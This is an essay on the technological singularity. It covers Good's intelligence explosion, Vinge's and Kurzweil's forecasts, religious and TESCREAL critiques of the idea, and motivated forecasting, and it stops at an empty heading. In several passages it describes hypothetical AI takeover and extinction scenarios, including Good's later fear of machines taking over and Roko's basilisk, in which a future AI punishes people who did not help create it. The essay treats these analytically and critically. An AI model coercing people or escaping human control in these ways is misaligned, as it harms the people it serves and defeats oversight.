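# The psychological and cultural sources of singularity expectations, and how to tell foresight from motivated forecasting

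## What people expect from a singularity, and what critics say about the expectation

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast and too deep for people to foresee or control. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his colleague John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, had spoken of progress approaching an "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea further back, to the American historian Henry Adams. Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of acceleration, and in 1909 he predicted that the curve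 of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Much confusion about the subject comes from treating three arguments as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defends one of them, complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that people mash them together into "Singularity paste". The arguments have different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

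### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can. Its successors would design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion".

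Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this is the weak step in his argument. A machine that can design a better machine starts a chain of improvements, which takes off only if the gains do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Yudkowsky used an analogy with nuclear fission to explain the condition that each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Good's premises do not determine that average. If it is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting the first. If it is 0.9, the total is ten. Above one, the total grows until it meets a physical limit.

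Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* splits the loop into three, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round of improvement means training a new model, while expanding chip production means building new factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, better chips as well, or all three, and each of these forecasts implies a different speed.

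Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good tend to omit this sentence. They also drop his proviso that the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing the machines' takeover. Good therefore drew both the hopeful and the catastrophic form of this version from the same argument.

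### Vinge's horizon

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As a novelist, he had noticed that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between.

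Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's by arguing that the future would become unknowable because something smarter than people would be doing the inventing, not just because progress would be fast. Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, will move, you must play at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still guess who will win, so the claim goes too far. Some predictions about a smarter mind may be possible even if most are not.

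In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because a friend had teased that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. He named four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on steady improvement in hardware. He also argued that nobody could stop the process, because each advance gives such a large competitive advantage that a country that bans it only hands the lead to another.

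Vinge held that the future was opaque, yet he said a good deal about it. The worst outcomes he described were physical extinction and, which he thought might be more frightening, a world in which minds equivalent to human ones serve as components inside larger machines. He also described a golden age and immortality as the best outcome, but doubted that it was as different from the worst as it looked, because a morality designed for separate individuals does not fit minds that can merge, copy and enlarge themselves.

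### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts the singularity by extrapolation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so its pace rises exponentially. In his account, each technique follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. Another then takes over, and the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth.

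His best evidence concerns computers. He plotted calculations per second per thousand dollars for 49 machines across the twentieth century and found that the figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology on that curve, so he expected growth to continue after Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, ended.

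He then extends the argument from computers to progress in general. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times, and so on. The first decade then yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, and all ten together 20,460. (If the rate climbs smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total is nearer 14,800.) The problem with the calculation is its unit, because a year of "progress", unlike computation per dollar, can't be measured without someone deciding which breakthroughs to count.

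Strictly speaking, this version contains no singularity, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil concedes that growth would stay finite and would only look like a rupture to people as they are now. He defines the event as change so rapid and profound that it breaks the fabric of human history, and he gives it a date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his two best-known claims, that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human being can do and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Progress at light speed*, in The Christian Science Monitor, shows that the 2045 date was already in circulation when his book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005.

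Kurzweil is the most hopeful of the three. He expects people to attain "a form of immortality" by storing their minds as files, and he calls the singularity the goal of civilisation. But he also devotes a section of his essay to "grave new dangers", including engineered pathogens and microscopic robots that copy themselves without limit.

### The same forecast with opposite feelings

Yudkowsky argues that the three versions support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Extending today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, contradicts Vinge, who thinks such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts Good, whose account implies that progress should depart from the old trend once machines do the research. Kurzweil responds to Vinge that people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life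 after the singularity.

By contrast, whether people hope for a singularity or dread it has little bearing on which version they expect. Kurzweil often appeared opposite Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued in *Wired* for giving up certain dangerous technologies, and organisers billed them as optimist and pessimist. Kurzweil reports that he usually ended up defending Joy, because they agreed that the technologies were feasible and other panellists denied it. Simple psychological explanations, such as the idea that people believe in the singularity because they want it, have difficulty accounting for Joy and for Good's views after 1998.

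### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, ask who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to transform society, leaving aside whether the change would be good or bad. AGI is a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Transformationalists think it is coming and will change society profoundly, while sceptics doubt this. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, depending on how certain its members claim to be.

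Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists because they think the change is inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist because he thinks it is likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible, neither of which he considers guaranteed. Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute that progress is exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that the supposed exponential is the middle stretch of an S-curve, which looks much like an exponential until growth slows. Strong sceptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden reject long-range forecasting itself, because they think nobody can say anything useful about technology that far ahead.

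Fisher and Severini identify three underlying disagreements, none of which they regard as technical. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone could recognise it there. Their chief example of a doubter is the philosopher John Searle. The second is the time frame that a responsible forecast may cover. The economist Daron Acemoglu stops at ten years, while Kurzweil's curve begins at the Big Bang. The third is the trajectory of technology, which Fisher and Severini describe as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster, and growth is steady if the two keep pace. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next easier and the result is a singularity.

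They conclude that science cannot settle these questions and that the transformationalist case rests on something like faith in technology. This seems too strong for the third question, and their own evidence counts against it. They cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Given that measurement, the disagreement is about whether machines that do research could add to the total effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Nobody knows yet, but more data would bear on the answer. Kurzweil's argument also requires more than Good's, because it depends on a pattern that has held throughout history, while Good's needs only machines that can do the work of designing machines and returns that hold up once they begin.

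The question has become pressing in 2026 because people who build AI systems now discuss it in print. In September, 22 researchers, including scientists at AI laboratories, published a paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Exame (September 2026), in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, reported one of the paper's tentative extrapolations, that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Some executives go further. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that the singularity is already under way, though he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is Kurzweil's version rather than Vinge's. Specialists polled in the spring expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives 2050 as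 its median expert's date for AGI. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The survey also defines AGI demandingly, as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate a great deal of AI research without meeting that definition, so the 2028 and 2050 forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest.

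### The charge against the expectation

Besides addressing the arguments, many critics try to explain why people believe them. They point to religious stories about the end of the world, fear of death, love of drama, money or loyalty to a group. Participants in the debate explain each other's views in the same way. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who sorts those who warn about AI into naive ideologues and opportunists who would profit from regulation. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the optimists' vision to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google over his fears about AI, attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

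Critics claim that people expect a singularity because of something other than the evidence, and that nobody should therefore trust the expectation. Psychologists and historians can investigate the first claim. The second does not follow from it without a further premise about how the cause of the expectation relates to the truth of the forecast.

Barrat suspects that Good's wartime work at Bletchley Park inspired his 1965 paper. Good had seen computing machines help defeat a mortal threat, and Barrat thinks he hoped they would do so again. The evidence is circumstantial, and Good told an interviewer in 1996 that work on neural networks prompted the paper. If Barrat is right, the war would explain why Good wrote "survival", but it would not weaken the step in his argument from better designers to better machines. That step does have a gap, which readers can find without knowing where Good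 spent the war.

Forecasts also fail without wishful thinking. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and rising. Modis chose the wrong curve or fitted it too early, which explains the error without assuming that he wanted fewer people online.

Expecting AGI can help bring it about, even if the expectation arose for poor reasons. Governments and companies that believe AGI is inevitable race to build it first, and Fisher and Severini think this race, more than any law of progress, might make it inevitable.

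The causal claim is still worth examining. Yudkowsky complained about critics who dismiss the whole subject as "geek religion", and he is right that they have refuted none of the three arguments. But Good, Vinge and Kurzweil are more confident than their arguments justify. Good wrote "unquestionably", Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen it will, and Kurzweil has called it humanity's "destiny". Searle's arguments also don't justify the flat denial that a machine could ever be intelligent. If wishes, fears or interests are biasing the forecasts on either side, the first place to look for their influence is where confidence exceeds what the arguments support.

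## The singularity as a religious end-time story

Apocalypticism is the belief that a radically different order will soon replace the present one. Millennialism is the belief that a perfected collective life on earth is coming. Its name comes from chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation, where Christ reigns with his saints for a thousand years. Christians have long disagreed about how that reign begins. Premillennialists think the world is too corrupt to improve on its own, so Christ must return first, amid disasters. Postmillennialists think believers will build the kingdom gradually and Christ will return at the end of the thousand years. The historian of religion Catherine Wessinger renamed the two outlooks catastrophic and progressive millennialism so that scholars could apply the terms to movements outside Christianity, including secular ones.

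Kurzweil's singularity forecast is progressive, since he expects people to reach a perfected life through steady, compounding improvements in existing technologies. Forecasts in which machines overturn the human order within a few years are closer to the catastrophic kind, although many leave out the perfected life that is supposed to follow.

The singularity has been called "the Rapture for nerds" since at least 1998, when a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* used the phrase to mock the idea. The Rapture is the belief, common among American evangelicals, that Christ will lift the faithful bodily into heaven. In May 2011, on the eve of a date that the radio preacher Harold Camping had set for it, the bioethics writer Wesley J. Smith compared the two events in First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011). He wrote that both happen at a specific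 moment, rest on faith and promise immortal bodies. He concluded that transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond biological limits such as ageing and death, were in no position to laugh at Camping's followers.

A list of parallels doesn't explain why people expect a singularity. To conclude that religion produces this expectation, a critic has to show that the expectation shares distinctive features with Jewish and Christian apocalypses, that the likeness is too close to be chance, and that a common cultural pattern explains it better than the alternatives. Scholars have worked mostly on the first step.

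### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed case. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans into purified bodies fit to live there. His sources include Revelation, the letters of Paul, and the Jewish books 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. Both Jewish books were written after Rome destroyed the Jerusalem temple in AD 70, and they address why God let his people suffer.

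Geraci's modern sources are popular science books, above all those of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) matches passages from these books to each element. It illustrates alienation with Moravec's complaint that the worst aspect of a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Kurzweil and Moravec both think that biological minds will never match machines. Geraci illustrates the new world with Kurzweil's prediction that the "dumb" matter of the universe will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and with Moravec's similar picture of robots spreading thought through space. His example of the new bodies is uploading, the proposal to copy a mind from a brain into a computer. Kurzweil adds that a virtual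 body is enough for a mind in a virtual environment.

There are two more parallels beyond the original three. Ancient apocalyptic writers held that God had fixed the outcome in advance, and Kurzweil and Moravec give evolution much the same role, claiming that it leads inevitably to superior machines. Both men also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them accurately enough. Because they regard a person as a pattern, they consider such a copy as good as the original. Geraci and Robinson later restated the comparison in four parts and put dualism first, meaning a view that values mind over body and software over hardware.

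Some of the parallels are closer than others. Resurrection is the most impressive, because it is a specific and odd thing to expect of computers. Alienation is the loosest, because 4 Ezra protests against injustice while Moravec objects to inefficiency, and nobody in Moravec's books corresponds to Rome. Geraci also acknowledges that the writers he groups together don't all agree. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and David Levy, who writes about relationships with robots, doesn't commit himself on uploading.

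It is also unclear how far these books represent people who expect a singularity. Geraci surveyed robotics hobbyists, mainly through a robotics website, and found that 30% had read at least one book of this kind. The respondents chose to take part, and the figure doesn't show how many believed what they read. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before he asked. He also cites a special report on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, as evidence of the idea's growing importance, although he says most of the contributors thought the event very distant or impossible. Such attention shows that engineers had heard of the idea, but it is poor evidence that they had absorbed a theology.

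### Whether the likeness is too close for chance

Geraci drew up his list of features when he already knew both bodies of writing. Any two long, vivid accounts of the future will share something, and a scholar looking for similarities can leave out the differences. A fairer test would fix the list first and then count how often its features appear in many forecasts, including some that nobody considers religious.

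Even a rough comparison with other forecasts causes trouble for the argument. Nuclear war threatened to end the present order suddenly and within people's lifetimes, and the scientists who warned of it kept a symbolic clock that counted down to midnight. Some writing on climate change describes a corrupt present, a point of no return and a restored earth for those who change their ways. Neither topic involves new bodies or a guaranteed paradise, so a strict reading of Geraci's list would exclude both. But a strict reading also excludes much of what people now say about AI. Yudkowsky predicts that superhuman machines will kill everyone on earth, leaving no faithful remnant to inherit anything, whereas ancient apocalypses were written to console. Good's 1965 argument has no purified bodies, no heaven and hardly any alienation. A list loose enough to include the AI pessimists would also include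 the physicists who feared hydrogen bombs, while a stricter one would cover mostly Moravec, Kurzweil and their admirers.

The singularity story also differs from religious ones. Ancient apocalypses usually end with God rewarding the righteous and punishing the wicked, but Kurzweil's future has no such judgement. The nearest equivalent is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted in 2010 by a user of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. It imagines a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats such thought experiments as implicit religion and observes that the community behind them openly derides religion while returning to its tropes. The example supports the critics, although Yudkowsky deleted the post and few people who expect a singularity have ever planned their lives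 around it.

The resemblance could also come from common human wishes, rather than from borrowing or chance. People everywhere complain of death, disease and ignorance, and anyone who imagines a power great enough to remove these, whether God or a computer, will imagine a world without them. Two traditions can therefore arrive at the same hope without contact. Editors of ancient manuscripts face a similar problem when they want to prove that one scribe copied another. They look for shared mistakes, because both scribes could have arrived at the correct readings independently. By that standard, immortality is weak evidence of borrowing, since nearly everyone would ask for it. Only odd and needless details would be strong evidence, and the simulated dead are perhaps the best candidate.

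### The contrast with Japan

Geraci tests the cultural explanation by looking at Japan, which has computers and robots but a different religious inheritance. In Shinto, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in rocks, rivers and manufactured things as well as in people. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some visitors offered prayers to a golden automaton that the biologist Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci concludes that the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life and that their religion offers a different story from the Western one of minds escaping from bodies.

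This evidence is suggestive but weak. Geraci's examples concern how people treat robots, but the cultural explanation depends on fewer Japanese than Westerners expecting a singularity, and he gives no figures for that. Mori's remark means less than journalists have claimed, as Geraci points out, because in Buddhism everything shares in the Buddha-nature and Mori denied that anyone could be sure a robot would become conscious. Two countries are also a very small sample, and Japan and the United States differ in their labour markets, popular fiction and industrial policy, any of which might affect how people feel about robots. Geraci concedes that the work on Japan requires "considerably more data" and that scholars had no idea how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there.

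Some evidence from Japan points the other way. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, has said for years that a singularity is coming, and he has invested accordingly. But he studied in California, so Western stories may have shaped his view. Western stories have also entered Japanese religion. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, combined Buddhist ideas with prophecies from the Book of Revelation.

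### Tracing who read whom

A resemblance between two beliefs can at best suggest that one descends from the other. To make the case for descent, historians need to find a chain of people who read, met or taught each other. Historians of the singularity usually name three ancestors.

The oldest is Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian. He believed humanity's "common task" was to use science to raise every dead ancestor and to settle other planets to house them. Fedorov encouraged the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of rocket theory, and historians group the two with several other thinkers as the Russian cosmists. The religious origin of Fedorov's ideas is beyond dispute, and his task closely anticipates Moravec's simulated dead. But it is hard to show that he influenced Moravec, since a book-length selection of his work in English came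 out only in 1990, two years after Moravec's *Mind Children*. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, took the cosmist name for his *Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. He explained that earlier cosmists had held views sympathetic to his own, which accounts for the name but not for where his views came from.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, which his superiors kept out of print during his lifetime, he argued that evolution produces ever greater complexity and consciousness. He believed that human thought had already formed a layer around the planet, the noosphere, and would eventually converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. The links to transhumanism are clearer here. The biologist Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay "Transhumanism" gave the movement its name,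 knew Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English translation of his book. But Huxley didn't get the idea from Teilhard. He had been arguing for a religion without revelation since the 1920s, long before they met, and his introduction says the two had followed parallel roads since their youth. In 1994 the physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the term Omega Point for a theory in which computers at the end of the universe resurrect everyone who has ever lived. Kurzweil's statement in *The Singularity Is Near* that evolution moves towards the traditional conception of God without quite reaching it also closely resembles Teilhard's view.

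Henry Adams fits the religious account worst, even though his forecast looks the most like a modern one. The date of 2025 that Fisher and Severini quote comes from his 1909 essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". Borrowing from physical chemistry, Adams supposed that human thought passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam, and that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years, the next two would last 20 years and about four and a half, and the limit would fall around 2025.

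The method is worthless, since the answer depends on the unit. Four hundred years are 4,800 months. The square root of 4,800 months is about 69 months, and the square root of that is about eight months, so anyone who counts in months reaches the limit of thought in 2006. But its faults come from bad physics rather than religion. Adams had lost his religious faith early, he promised nobody salvation, and the following year he published a gloomy essay about the universe running out of usable energy. His case shows that a person can extrapolate a curve to a vertical line without expecting salvation.

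Religious thinkers, particularly Teilhard, influenced some of the ideas about resurrection and cosmic purpose that surround the singularity. Nobody has identified a comparable religious source for Good's argument.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

A defender of the religious explanation can answer that no chain of readers is needed, because the Western idea of progress is Christian in origin and everyone brought up with it inherits the pattern. The German philosopher Karl Löwith made this case in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that Greek and Roman historians saw events as recurring in cycles, and that the question of where history as a whole was going came from Jews and Christians, who expected a final fulfilment. In his view, modern philosophers of history kept the idea that history moves toward a fulfilment but dropped God. His best example is Marx, in whose work the proletariat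 takes the place of a chosen people and the classless society takes the place of the kingdom of God.

Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that to prove a modern idea is a secularised religious one, a historian has to identify something that was once religious and show that the same thing later took secular form. He argued that progress fails this test, because in Christian eschatology, the doctrine of last things, God breaks into history from outside, while a believer in progress extends into the future a process already at work in the present. Blumenberg traced the modern idea of progress to astronomy, where discoveries required records from many generations, and to the seventeenth-century quarrel over whether modern authors could equal the ancients.

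Blumenberg thought Christianity had taught people to expect an answer to the question of what history as a whole means. When the Christian answer lost authority, the question remained, and thinkers stretched the modest idea of progress to answer it. He called this "reoccupation".

The dispute is unsettled, but Blumenberg's account seems to fit the singularity better. Kurzweil starts with the cost per calculation of successive machines, which has no source in Revelation, and ends with the awakening of the universe, which his data cannot support. Löwith would have to find the theology in the data from the start. Blumenberg explains why someone with a decent curve about computers might feel obliged to say what the cosmos is for, and his account lets us judge the curve separately from the theology.

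### The TESCREAL thesis and the replies to it

The most prominent current version of the religious charge comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticise. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism (an early form of organised transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (Yudkowsky's community, devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (the use of evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously to ethics). In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that twentieth-century atheists lost the meaning and hope that religion had offered, so they invented a replacement. In Torres's account, heaven is a civilisation that people build for themselves, resurrection is the freezing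 of corpses for later revival, and AGI is the God that believers have to create because he doesn't yet exist. Torres thinks that those who want to accelerate AI and those who fear it share this faith, since the second group mainly worries about losing the utopia that a hostile AI would destroy.

The thesis also includes a second line of descent, from the Anglo-American eugenics movement to the drive towards AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, makes this claim in summarising her paper with Torres. Huxley appears in this line too, because he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But he also ran UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and nobody infers from this that conservation is a branch of eugenics or of Teilhard's theology. His place in both lines is therefore a reason for caution about inferring descent from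 one person's involvement.

Torres has good evidence that the groups overlap. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement, Goertzel came out of it too, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two institutes that study existential risk, was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. The claim that the shared worldview is a central reason why companies pursue AGI is harder to assess, because Torres accepts that profit also drives them and offers no way to tell how much each motive contributes. The Truthdig article first describes a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, but later as anyone with links to more than one, which is a far larger group.

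Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* examines this weakness. Brennan grants that the label captures assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share beneath their disagreement, much as a medieval peasant would notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But an assumption behind a debate is different from a creed that each participant holds. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan is also untroubled by the word "religion", because atheists have openly sought meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is over the factual question of whether AI might drive humanity extinct within a few decades. People who think it might will put that risk ahead of climate change whatever their philosophy.

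This last point is too simple. Philosophy does affect how much someone will give up for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, and longtermists have defended some very large sacrifices. But Brennan is right that the probability of the catastrophe matters a great deal, and Torres's genealogy doesn't help anyone estimate it.

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object to the TESCREAL thesis from the left. Their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" accuses Gebru and Torres of linking people and institutions the way conspiracy theorists do, and of ignoring the progressive wing of each philosophy. They defended this view again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The accusation of conspiracy thinking seems unfair to the part of the thesis that records overlaps, since the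 people involved never hid them. It is stronger against the suggestion that a shared origin makes the separate philosophies a single thing.

The critics' arguments may have religious roots too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attacking techno-utopians as secret millennialists echoes theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and Christian postmillennialism. If that is right, both sides have religious roots, and those roots don't help a reader decide which side to believe.

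### What believers offer besides faith

The blogger Steven Kaas gave the standard reply in "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", arguing that people who expect a singularity appeal to natural mechanisms that others can check, such as Good's feedback loop and Kurzweil's computing trend. Geraci acknowledges this difference in *Engineering Prophecies*. He thinks the religious parallels "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, but he notes that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to real achievements as evidence of a trend.

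Camping also calculated his date, so numbers alone don't make the difference. He added 7,000 years to the year in which he placed Noah's flood. People could check his addition but not his premise that a biblical verse sets that interval. A mechanism helps only if people can observe or test each link between the present and the predicted event.

The claims that most closely resemble Revelation have the worst mechanisms. Nobody has described how to recover the mind of a person who died a century ago and left a few letters and photographs, because the information that made up the mind no longer exists in any form that anyone knows how to read. The claims with the best mechanisms, such as faster chips and software that helps to write software, bear almost no resemblance to Revelation. Kaas's reply therefore defends Good's forecasts fairly well and Kurzweil's only in part. It also suggests using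 the religious comparison as a prompt to look for missing steps where a forecast starts to promise what religions promise.

Some believers no longer resist the comparison with religion. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" in 1999, wrote in 2005 of the need for a new religion, and has since conceded that AI is in a sense his religion. The National Catholic Reporter describes the way people in Silicon Valley talk about AI as increasingly religious. Such remarks are good evidence of what the expectation does for the people who hold it, but weaker evidence of where it came from, because a person can reach a conclusion on technical grounds and later find it consoling. What the remarks show also depends on how religion is defined. Geraci classifies transhumanism as a religion using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in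 relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is broad enough to include a philosopher's argument that no machine could ever be a person.

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker makes the same charge in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among technology billionaires, which reduces every problem to a technical one, suits the growth of their companies and promises to free them from all limits, including death. He also argues that exponential trends in nature and industry always end, that chip components are nearing the size of atoms and can't keep shrinking, and that space is a far worse place to live than the enthusiasts admit. These arguments vary in quality, and the one about chips doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion driven by better software, but other people can test them.

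In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) compares warnings about AI with the end-time texts of Judaism and Christianity, in which upheaval comes before a new Eden. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The resemblance alone doesn't support that conclusion. Warnings about nuclear weapons followed the same pattern, yet the governments that negotiated test bans in response were dealing with real fallout.

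## How wishes and ordinary errors bend forecasts

Critics who trace belief in the singularity to religion often also say that people expect it because they want it. Psychologists have been testing whether wanting something makes people think it more likely since the early 1950s, and the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. People also misjudge the future badly when they have no stake in it, so a bad forecast doesn't by itself show that the forecaster was swayed by a wish.

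### What motivated forecasting is

A forecast is motivated when a wish, fear or interest shifts the estimate in a way the evidence does not justify, whether or not the forecaster notices. The test is whether she would give the same estimate if she had the same evidence but the opposite wish. If she would, the forecast is not motivated, however strongly she feels about the outcome. If her estimate would change, the forecast is motivated unless the evidence justifies the change.

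Wanting an outcome is usually no reason to expect it, except when the forecaster can affect the outcome. A runner who wants to win a race will train harder, so her wish gives her a good reason to expect a better result. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, use this example to explain why psychologists study outcomes that the forecaster can't affect. The head of an AI laboratory is to some extent in the runner's position. If he wants AGI by 2030 and directs thousands of engineers, his wish makes it somewhat more likely, and a forecast that allows for this is not biased. A prediction can also help to fulfil itself by influencing other people, as in the race for AGI that Fisher and Severini describe. Such a forecast may come true even if the forecaster had no good grounds for it, so a correct prediction doesn't rule out motivated forecasting.

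An executive who privately expects AGI in 2045 but tells investors 2030 is lying, though his own judgement may be sound. Another executive may have talked himself into believing 2030. In principle, offering each of them a large bet on that date would tell them apart, because the liar would refuse to stake his own money on it.

An overly optimistic forecast can be an honest mistake rather than the result of wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may underestimate their risk of a disease simply because nobody has told them what makes a person vulnerable to it. So a record of over-optimistic dates for AI, like the one Vinge's friend teased him about, is not in itself evidence that hope misled the forecasters.

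A harder case is a researcher who goes into AI safety because she already believes that superhuman machines are coming, and whose salary and reputation depend on that belief twenty years later. A survey would probably find that people like her expect AGI sooner than other people do. A critic might put this down to self-interest, but her belief came first and led to that interest.

The same puzzle comes up in elections. In 1932, according to figures that Krizan and Windschitl cite, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Wishful thinking would explain this, but so would a tendency to back the expected winner, or some fact about a candidate that made voters both like him and expect him to win.

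By the definition, the researcher's career did not bias her original estimate, since she had no career when she formed it. But her job may have kept her from changing her mind since then when she should have, which can be checked by looking at how she has revised her estimate over the years. If she raises it after encouraging results but doesn't lower it after disappointing ones, her interest is probably affecting her judgment. Comparing her with the general public won't settle this, because she also knows more than they do. Researchers who have left the field make a fairer comparison, but some of them left because they had stopped believing. Studies of real careers can't fully avoid this problem, but laboratory experimenters can avoid it by deciding at random what each participant will want.

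### Whether people expect what they want

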